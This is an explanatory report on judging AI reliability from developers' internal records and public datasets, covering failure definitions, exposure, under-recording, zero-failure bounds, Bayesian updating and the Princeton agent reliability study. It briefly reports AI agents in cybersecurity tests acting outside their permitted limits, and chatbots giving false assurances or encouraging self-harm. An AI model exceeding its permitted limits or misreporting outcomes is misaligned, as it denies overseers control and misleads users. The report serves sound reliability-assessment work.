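# Developers' internal failure records and public datasets as evidence of AI reliability

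## What reliability means and which records bear on it

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it performs its intended function over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. The idea comes from engineering, and aviation, nuclear power and car making have long used it. NIST, the US standards institute, took its definition of AI reliability from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723. Reliability differs from capability, since a chatbot that solves problems most people can't may still quote one customer in fifty the wrong phone bill.

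Evidence about reliability comes from developers' internal records and from public material. Developers record how their systems perform in real use, through sources such as conversations, error logs, incident tickets and miles driven. Everyone else relies on published test sets, collections of news reports, and whatever companies choose or are obliged to release. The internal records are closer to what users encounter, but developers have a stake in how reliable their systems appear and often keep the records private. Anyone can inspect the public material, though much of it differs greatly from ordinary use.

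### What a claim of reliability has to state

The claim "This chatbot is 99% reliable" means very little by itself. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence.

A failure is an outcome or action that violates a standard set in advance. For a billing chatbot, that might be telling a customer the wrong amount due, and for a driverless taxi, a collision. These standards vary. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts any underperformance against the intended function as a failure, and two people could apply that standard to the same chat logs and get quite different totals. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, but they count it as a success when a system detects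 a gap in its reasoning and passes the question to a human. A company that treats every handover to staff as a failure would give the same system a worse score.

A grader is a model or person that applies the definition, labelling each output as a failure or not under written instructions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to label ChatGPT replies, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. For a taxi, the grader may be an engineer who reviews sensor recordings and decides whether a hard stop was a near miss. Graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false flags than real failures. Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations really went wrong. A grader that catches all 50 but also flags 1% of the good ones will report about 150. Zhao (2026),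 in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that model graders have biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and that changing the grading instructions can shift the measured failure rate even if the service hasn't changed.

The operating conditions include the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks, users and circumstances a system meets in real use, and the share of each. A billing chatbot might get 70% simple questions about amounts due, 25% refund requests and 5% disputes that run over several months. A taxi might spend most of its time on dry suburban streets, or most of it downtown at night in the rain. Zhao illustrates the effect with an evaluation from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and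 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths of the easier sort would get correct answers about 87% of the time. If nine-tenths were of the harder sort, the same model would be right about 59% of the time.

The evidence for a reliability figure has to cover enough use to support it. That use is measured as exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Exposure is usually counted in conversations for the chatbot and in miles for the taxi. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls. A reliability claim should also state the exposure it applies to, because the chance of a failure grows with use. If a chatbot fails in 0.5% of conversations, and the failures are independent, a user has a 99.5% chance of getting through one conversation without a failure but only a 61% chance of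 getting through a hundred. A taxi that collides once per million miles on average has a 99% chance of driving 10,000 miles without a collision, and about a 37% chance of driving a million.

Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change a prompt, model, tool or policy, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold. Developers also need new evidence when they put a new model behind the same chat window or when a taxi service moves to a snowier city.

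Zhao gives an example of a claim that meets all these demands. It concerns a specified version of a customer-support chatbot serving a specified population of customers. The operator accepts the chatbot for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of a serious failure in one conversation is below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5%. Serious failures might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, or telling the customer that a problem is solved when it isn't. The claim is useful because another assessor could test it and find it false.

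### Why a count of failures is not a rate

Suppose chatbot A had 50 failures in 10,000 conversations last month and chatbot B had 20 in 1,000. A had more failures but a lower failure rate, 0.5% compared with B's 2%. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that among four companies testing self-driving cars in California between 2017 and 2019, Waymo had the most exits from self-driving mode but the fewest per mile.

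Dividing by exposure is still not enough, because nobody counts failures directly. They count the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. The recording probability is the chance that a failure which happened is noticed and entered in a given record. A customer who receives a wrong bill and simply pays it leaves no trace in the complaints file. A taxi collision with an ambulance at the scene will almost certainly reach a record, whereas a scraped bollard may not. The number in any record is therefore a product:

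recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × recording probability

Suppose two companies' chatbots each fail in 100 of 10,000 conversations. If one company monitors closely and records 80 failures while the other records only 20, the first company's chatbot would appear to fail four times as often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes this problem in the misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

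Public databases miss even more cases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters a harm must pass to enter one. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it, and disclose it; then the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. If half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. A company's own incident file depends only on the first three filters, so at the same rate it would include one in eight. The rate is invented, but it's hard to dispute that internal files miss fewer cases, and this is a large part of the argument for using them.

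Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. These harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations of this kind rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. The levels are probably too high, since they rest on percentages that OpenAI measured on what it called challenging conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbots. The direction of the trend is more certain. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build largely from news articles, held two matching entries for 2024.

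Counting a system's faults instead of the failures they cause is misleading in a similar way. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A long list of closed bug tickets is therefore weak evidence of how many failures users will experience.

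### Who holds which records

The available sources differ in who holds them, what they contain, and whether they come with a denominator.

| Source | Who holds it | What it records | Does it include exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | Developer or operator | Conversations, telemetry, miles driven | Yes, for the use that the logs cover |
| Incident tickets | Developer or operator | Failures that staff or users noticed, often with cause and repair | No, but the holder can take it from the logs |
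| Public benchmarks | Anyone | Results on a fixed set of test tasks | Yes, but in test runs |
| Public chat datasets | Anyone | Real conversations from consenting users | Only the size of the sample |
| Incident databases | Non-profit and international bodies; open to all | AI failures and harms, mostly from the news | No |
| Mandatory reports | Regulators; sometimes open to all | Events that a law defines | Sometimes |
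| Published post-mortems | The organisation that had or investigated the failure; open to all | One failure: cause, detection, repair, lessons | Rarely |

Internal logs are the richest of these records, but they have gaps. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The failure rates therefore don't cover uses such as checking spreadsheets at work.

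The number of attempts on a public benchmark is known exactly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and had them repeat each task, which shows whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again. But a success rate on test tasks can't be assumed to hold for a particular group's use unless someone shows that the tasks match that use.

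Public chat datasets supply some of the missing realism. The best known, WildChat, contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish what they and the model wrote. The prompts are real, but they reflect how people used chatbots at the time, and the replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To learn about a current model, a researcher has to give it the old conversations and grade its replies.

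Incident databases cover a wide range of failures but don't record how much the systems were used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor, which sorts news articles automatically, listed 9,218. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection devoted mainly to AI agents, warns that none of its counts estimates how often failures occur. One independent research site supplies the largest block of the registry's entries, so its totals depend heavily on what that site covers.

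Mandatory reports vary with the law that requires them. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). These reports cover both failures and exposure. Federal crash reports are less complete. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) calculated a crash rate for Waymo using crashes from the federal file, but had to estimate the miles from the company's announcements. For other kinds of AI, the public often gets no reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report catastrophic ones, but Mengesha and colleagues found no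 requirement in either law to publish the reports.

A post-mortem is a written account of one failure. Several organisations, including Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, published accounts in July and August 2026 after AI agents in cybersecurity tests acted outside their permitted limits. Post-mortems can explain how a failure happened in far more detail than a log entry. They can't show how many similar runs went well, and the organisation decides which failures to write up. Companies also analyse failures internally, tracing each one to its causes, but they don't publish most of that work.

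### Private data and operational data

"Private data" refers to who can see a record, while "real-world data" refers to where the record came from. People often use the terms interchangeably because developers hold most operating records.

OpenAI has private benchmarks, including a question set called OpenAI-Proof QA and a set of coding tasks called MonorepoBench. Outsiders can't check the results, and keeping the tasks secret doesn't make them more realistic. Williams and colleagues had a model read transcripts and guess whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of benchmarks, including the private ones, as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. So when a company reports that its system succeeded in 95% of internal tests, the fact that the tests were internal doesn't strengthen the evidence. The strength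 of the evidence depends partly on whether the tests drew on real use and whether anyone else can repeat them.

Operating records can also be public. WildChat is one example. Another is California's mileage and collision reports, which companies would keep private if the law did not make them public. For most AI systems, only companies hold the useful denominators, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends partnerships with the organisations that deploy AI as the most direct way to get them. AI agents have no equivalent of the California reports. Pan and colleagues looked for a field repository that links each agent failure to the amount of use, the software version and the tools involved, and concluded that none exists yet.

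## What statistical theory says about rare failures and unrepresentative samples

Suppose a company tests its billing chatbot on 500 questions and finds no mistakes. The chatbot may still make mistakes, since a system that fails once in a thousand uses would pass such a test about 60% of the time. Statistical theory can show which failure rates a clean result rules out, and how far off a measured rate may be if the test questions differ from real ones, some failures go unnoticed, or the company has changed the model since the test.

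### What a run without failures rules out

If a system fails with probability p in each use, it gets through one use with probability 1 − p. If the uses are also independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, its chance of getting through n of them is

P(no failures in n uses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is high, a run of n uses without a failure is unlikely, so a failure-free run is evidence against a high p. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a failure-free run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After n uses without a failure, an assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

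For the 500-question test, the bound is 0.6%, or one failure in 167 uses. A chatbot that handles a million conversations a day could pass the test and still make 6,000 mistakes a day. If the company had graded a million logged conversations and found no failures, the bound would be three in a million, or three mistakes a day. The customer-support chatbot in Zhao's example needs far less evidence because its limit on serious failures is 2.5%. It would qualify after 119 randomly chosen conversations with no serious failure.

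Road deaths are very rare per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate, where n is the number of miles driven, gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would support the same kind of claim about injuries.

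The 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes that nobody dies. Once failures occur, the precision of the estimated rate depends on how many there have been. With x failures, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that precision if their death rate matched that of human drivers, which would take about 400 years. An assessor testing a chatbot would also need 96 failures, which would be expected in 9,600 conversations if the failure rate is 1%, but in 960 million if it is one in 10 million.

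In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, the car-safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated because later work had explored the limits of such calculations. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) replied that he saw nothing dated in the paper's questions, calculations or answers.

A large sample can also miss a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a sample of one million contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10%, so even a developer with a perfect grader would probably find nothing. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed would have had about a 12% chance of including such a failure. A developer would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Yet if the service handles 10 million conversations a day, the failure will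 happen about once a day after release.

All these figures assume that uses are independent, but real uses are often related. If a benchmark's 500 tasks are variations on 50 templates, and a model always passes or fails all ten versions of a template together, the test contains only 50 independent trials and the bound is 6%, ten times looser. Pan and colleagues found signs that exits from self-driving mode were related in their data on cars in California. Waymo's monthly count of exits varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. Waymo's rate of exits seemed to be falling slightly when the researchers assumed independence, but they could not tell the trend from zero once they allowed for the extra variation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a method for assessors who doubt that successive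 miles are independent.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft is required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

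In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the system would run for 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers could expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. One failure would also be far too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

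Engineers had hoped to shorten the test by repairing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the system's average time between failures at that point, and after the 130th, it was 70 times.

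Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version failed once in a million inputs, and the versions failed independently, two would fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million test inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. An engineer who can't assume independence has to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing as the original problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model also tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives a figure that is much too low.

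Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the system runs for a further t hours is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another thousand, and reaching an even chance of a billion failure-free hours takes a billion hours of testing without failure. A developer's good reputation doesn't add much. If a development method has met its target in all of n past projects, and nobody had a prior view of the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system falls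 short.

Under these arguments, the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000, though readers often attributed one to the arguments. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion target takes only about 1.3 years of testing.

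Chatbots share some of this advantage, since a company can run many test conversations at once. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that when computers make very long tests practical, the doubt is then about the test itself, especially whatever decides whether each output was right. In a chatbot test, the grader makes that decision. A company that wants to show a failure rate of one in 10 million needs a grader that misses almost no failures, and it has to recheck every reply the grader flags.

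### How prior evidence can shorten a test

Bayesian statistics lets developers use what they usually already know about a system before testing it. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then revise those probabilities as results come in. A Bayesian who reports 95% confidence means there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. The earlier calculation supports only the weaker statement that a system above the limit would rarely have produced such a clean record.

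Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this approach to the RAND problem. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that their car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Their confidence might come from having verified, by conventional methods, a simple backup system that can always stop the car. Their odds are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Zhao and colleagues cautiously assume that if the engineers are wrong, the car's death rate is barely above the human one, because that takes more driving to rule out than a higher rate would. Even under this assumption, 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with RAND's 275 million.

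The reduction in miles depends entirely on the engineers' 90% starting confidence. If they start with only 10% confidence, their odds are 1 to 9, the road test has to multiply them by 171, and the car needs 476 million miles. If one death occurs, engineers who start at 90% need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely at the start needs about 1.2 billion. However far the car drives, the engineers' starting beliefs can never support a claim that it is more than a hundred times safer than a human.

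The dispute is therefore about where strong prior confidence could come from. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes deriving it from assurance work, such as meeting the 71 objectives set for the most critical aircraft software. The more of this work engineers do, the more likely the software is to have no faults. That reasoning suits a short program that shuts down a reactor much better than it suits machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rules it out for self-driving cars, because nobody can expect their software to be free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical in general. They calculated that an observer who wants to believe, after a test of only a thousand hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have thought the chance nearly even before the test.

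Prior confidence also tends to rest on design reviews and simulations that only the developer has seen. An outsider who can't see them, or doesn't trust them, has no reason to start from 90% and will need many more miles than the developer.

### When the sample differs from real use

More data reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't help if the data come from the wrong mix of tasks. The failure rate that users meet is an average over the operational profile:

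overall failure rate = sum over task types of (share of use × failure rate for that type)

Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it fails 10.5% of the time. If hard tasks make up only 5% of real use, its failure rate there is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. The benchmark overstates the failure rate in real use more than fivefold, even if every answer was graded correctly.

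The mix of easy and hard tasks can also change which of two systems looks better. In this table, chatbot B is worse than chatbot A at easy tasks but better at hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Half-and-half benchmark | Real use, 5% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 1.95% |
| Chatbot B | 2% | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

A buyer who relied on the benchmark would choose B, even though B's users would see more failures than A's. But a law firm that sends the chatbot mostly hard tasks would still be right to choose B.

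Operating records can also have the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose the company that runs chatbot A logs a million conversations but leaves out business customers, who ask most of the hard questions, so hard tasks make up only 1% of the log. The measured failure rate will be about 1.19%, with a margin of error from chance of only 0.02 percentage points, but the true rate is 1.95%. A random sample of just 5,000 conversations from all customers would usually be closer, within 0.4 points of the true rate, despite its larger margin of error.

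An assessor who knows the profile can correct for the mix by measuring each task type separately and applying the formula. It then makes sense to test a larger share of hard tasks than users send, because hard tasks cause about half of chatbot A's failures but make up only a twentieth of its use. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of concentrated testing because random testing may rarely reach the riskiest conditions. They suggest feeding a system corrupted inputs, breaking its tools, or planting misleading content for an agent to find. These tests will produce high failure counts, which an assessor has to weight by how often such conditions occur before using them to estimate failures in ordinary use.

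The correction requires the profile, which is usually in the developer's logs, and some evidence on every type of task. Outsiders often lack both. If 1% of chatbot A's use is on tasks that nobody has tested, its failure rate on those tasks could be anything from zero to 100%, so its overall rate could be anything from about 1.9% to 2.9%.

The task types also have to be narrow enough that tasks within each one are about equally hard. If "refund requests" on a benchmark are short and polite while real ones are long and confused, reweighting by the share of refund requests won't help. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) addresses this by describing a car's surroundings as a probability distribution over detailed scenarios, which combine weather, light, traffic and road layout. In its example, the same city counts as two environments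 because difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that anyone could use results from one environment to predict reliability in another, because engineers had no measure of how demanding an environment was for software.

### When failures go unrecorded

Even in a log that covers all use, the number of recorded failures equals the amount of use times the failure rate times the probability that a failure is recorded, so a low recording probability can hide a high failure rate. Suppose chatbot C fails in 2% of conversations and its developer records one failure in ten, while chatbot D fails in 0.5% and its developer records eight in ten. In 100,000 conversations each, C will have 200 recorded failures and D will have 400, even though C fails four times as often.

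The same thing can happen to one company over time. If it halves its failure rate and better monitoring triples the share of failures it catches, its recorded failures will rise by half. A manager who judged the team by that number would rate it lower, even though both its failure rate and its monitoring had improved.

Road crashes are a well-documented example of underreporting. In the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, American drivers had an estimated 382 crashes per 100 million miles, but only 190, about half, were reported. Of an estimated 103 injuries over the same distance, 77 were reported, or about three-quarters. If a self-driving fleet had 250 crashes per 100 million miles and its sensors logged every one, it would look worse than human drivers when compared with their reported crashes, but better when compared with their estimated total.

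Missing records weaken the zero-failure bound as well. If each failure has a probability q of being recorded, n uses with no recorded failure show only that p × q is below 3/n, so the failure rate p may be as high as 3/(n × q). A million conversations without a recorded failure give a bound of three in a million if the company records every failure, and 30 in a million if it records a tenth of them. An assessor with no idea of q, as is usual with public incident databases, can't give a bound. Graders also wrongly flag good replies, which a company can correct for by checking a sample by hand.

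An assessor who knows only a range for the recording probability can still calculate a range for the true failure rate. If records show failures in 0.4% of conversations, and the company catches between 20% and 80% of failures, the true rate is between 0.5% and 2%. Comparing two systems takes less information. D has twice as many recorded failures per conversation as C, so D fails more often unless its developer catches at least twice the share of failures that C's developer does. An assessor may be able to judge whether that is the case without knowing either recording probability exactly.

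The economist Charles Manski developed a way to bound a rate without assuming anything about the missing cases. Suppose a company has graded 90% of its conversations and found failures in 1% of them. The other 10% might contain no failures or nothing but failures, so the overall rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%. The width of that range always equals the ungraded share. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends Manski's bounds for public incident data, where the unreported share is unknown and probably large. Those bounds will often be too wide to support a conclusion. A company can narrow its own bounds quickly by having staff grade a random sample of the remaining conversations.

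The same paper recommends a different check for comparisons between groups. Suppose highly automated systems cause harm at twice the rate of systems with human review. The reason might be that companies automate riskier work, and not that automation is dangerous. A statistic called the E-value measures how strong such a hidden difference would have to be. For a risk ratio RR it is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

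A ratio of 2 has an E-value of about 3.4. To account for the whole difference, riskier work would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among the automated systems and make harm at least 3.4 times as likely. The E-value covers only hidden differences between the groups, so a ratio with a high E-value can still be an artefact of uneven reporting.

### Why an update weakens old evidence

After an update, a developer has to decide how much the old version's operating records still count. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had passed the test described above, with 69 million miles and no deaths. If engineers were certain that the new version was no worse, they would need no new miles. If they were 99% confident of that, they would need about 19 million more miles without a death, and if they were 80% confident, about 170 million, well over twice the distance of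 the original test.

A car with a good predecessor can need more testing than the predecessor did, because the engineers have lost their best prior evidence. They began 90% confident that the old version was extremely safe, but they are only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the worst case, the remaining 20% is the chance that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is just over the limit. The old version's record would then contain no information about the new one.

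Milder changes also make earlier evidence count for less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software the same and changed only the season, with 90% confidence that summer driving was no riskier than winter driving. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then provided only as much evidence about summer safety as about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter driving helped less and less, because it couldn't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons were comparable. The researchers left software updates to future work.

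When software fails during a test, engineers might fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the repair made no difference. Restarting discards the failure, which is evidence that the software was less reliable than hoped. Even assuming that the repair made no difference may be too optimistic, since a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much harm a bad one could do. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

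Updates to AI models are often much larger than the repair of one fault. Zhao and colleagues put a thoroughly retrained machine-learning component in the same class as a new software architecture. A retrained chatbot may answer any question differently, including questions the previous version always got right, so its developer would struggle to justify 99% confidence that it is no worse on every serious kind of failure. Frequent updates therefore limit what a developer can conclude from even a complete set of logs. A company that grades a million conversations a month and replaces its model every three months cannot establish a bound below one failure in a million for any one version, unless it also counts evidence from earlier versions.

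## What tests on public benchmarks show about reliability

A public benchmark is a published set of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, its old logs become much weaker evidence, but anyone can run the old and new models on the same benchmark tasks and compare the results. Every system gets identical tasks, so one company can't score better because its customers ask easier questions. The benchmark also includes the right answers, whereas a developer grading logs often has to work out what a good reply would have been. Testers can also give a model the same task five times or break one of its tools halfway through, which a company wouldn't do while handling a real customer's request.

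### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two public benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, to measure what an accuracy score leaves out. They tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. People typically get over 90% right. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, talks to a simulated customer, and passes if the booking database ends up in the correct state.

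The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated attempts end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Five runs of each task under identical conditions |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, and faults in about a fifth of tool calls |
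| Predictability | Can the model tell when it is likely to be wrong? | The model rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does the model break rules, and how badly? | GPT-4o checks transcripts against rules such as verifying a customer's identity |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

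A reliability score of 0.85 doesn't mean an agent has an 85% chance of doing its job. Rabanser and colleagues accept the engineering definition of reliability but argue that nobody can yet apply it to AI agents, because the field hasn't settled what counts as a failure, which tasks agents will meet, or under what conditions. They designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly and the most accurate 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 for consistent outcomes. The less accurate agent was consistent mostly because it kept getting the same questions wrong.

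### Passing once and passing every time

A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model passes the task. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the model passes all five or fails all five, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three.

For someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, a more direct measure is the chance that it passes the same task in all of k runs, which researchers write as pass^k. The more flattering pass@k is the chance that it passes at least once. For a single task, if the runs are independent,

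all of k = pᵏ

at least one of k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark score averages an agent's success rates over all the tasks. Suppose agent A always passes 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of passing each task on any attempt. Both have an expected score of 80%, so the score alone doesn't show how consistently an agent performs when it repeats the same task.

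| | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Two AI systems can get the same score on an ordinary benchmark even if system A fails the same tasks every time and system B fails different tasks from run to run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guide on benchmark tests, explains that this difference matters because an operator can identify the tasks that A fails and deal with them, which is harder to do with B. B could still be the better choice for a programmer who can check each answer automatically and try again.

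Real models fall between two extremes, always failing the same questions and being equally likely to fail any question. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, lists an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. These figures imply that the model would answer about 50% of the questions correctly in both of two runs, compared with 62.8% at the first extreme and 39% at the second. On τ-bench, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, which imply that the model would pass about 74% of tasks in both of two runs.

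Because the study was open to checking, four readers independently found a statistical error in its consistency formula, and the group corrected it, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In the first version, the error gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, so four passes out of five scored the same as three. Outsiders can rarely check a company's internal figures for similar errors.

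### How far reliability rose

Newer models are much more accurate and somewhat more reliable. Averaged over τ-bench and GAIA, the 15 agents on the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that this Anthropic model, released in March 2024, passed 20.5% of τ-bench tasks with a reliability of 0.70. GPT-5.5, released two years later, passed 79.5% with a reliability of 0.89. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

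Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind accuracy. The apparent size of the lag depends partly on the scale. On τ-bench, accuracy quadrupled, but reliability couldn't because it started at 0.70 out of 1. It may be fairer to compare how far each was from perfect. The lag then almost disappears on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 failed about three-quarters fewer tasks than Claude 3 Haiku and had a reliability shortfall nearly two-thirds smaller (0.11 instead of 0.30). The lag is clearer on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 made 57% fewer errors than the least accurate agent but had a reliability shortfall only a third smaller.

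The dimensions of reliability also improved unevenly. Most models handled simulated outages and malformed data well, but some did noticeably worse when GPT-4o rewrote the instructions to look like hurried typing. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

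Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but many are still about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. The tracker measures this by pairing successes with failures and counting how often the model was more confident in the success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57. If a company had staff check only the answers this agent was unsure about, they would miss many of its mistakes.

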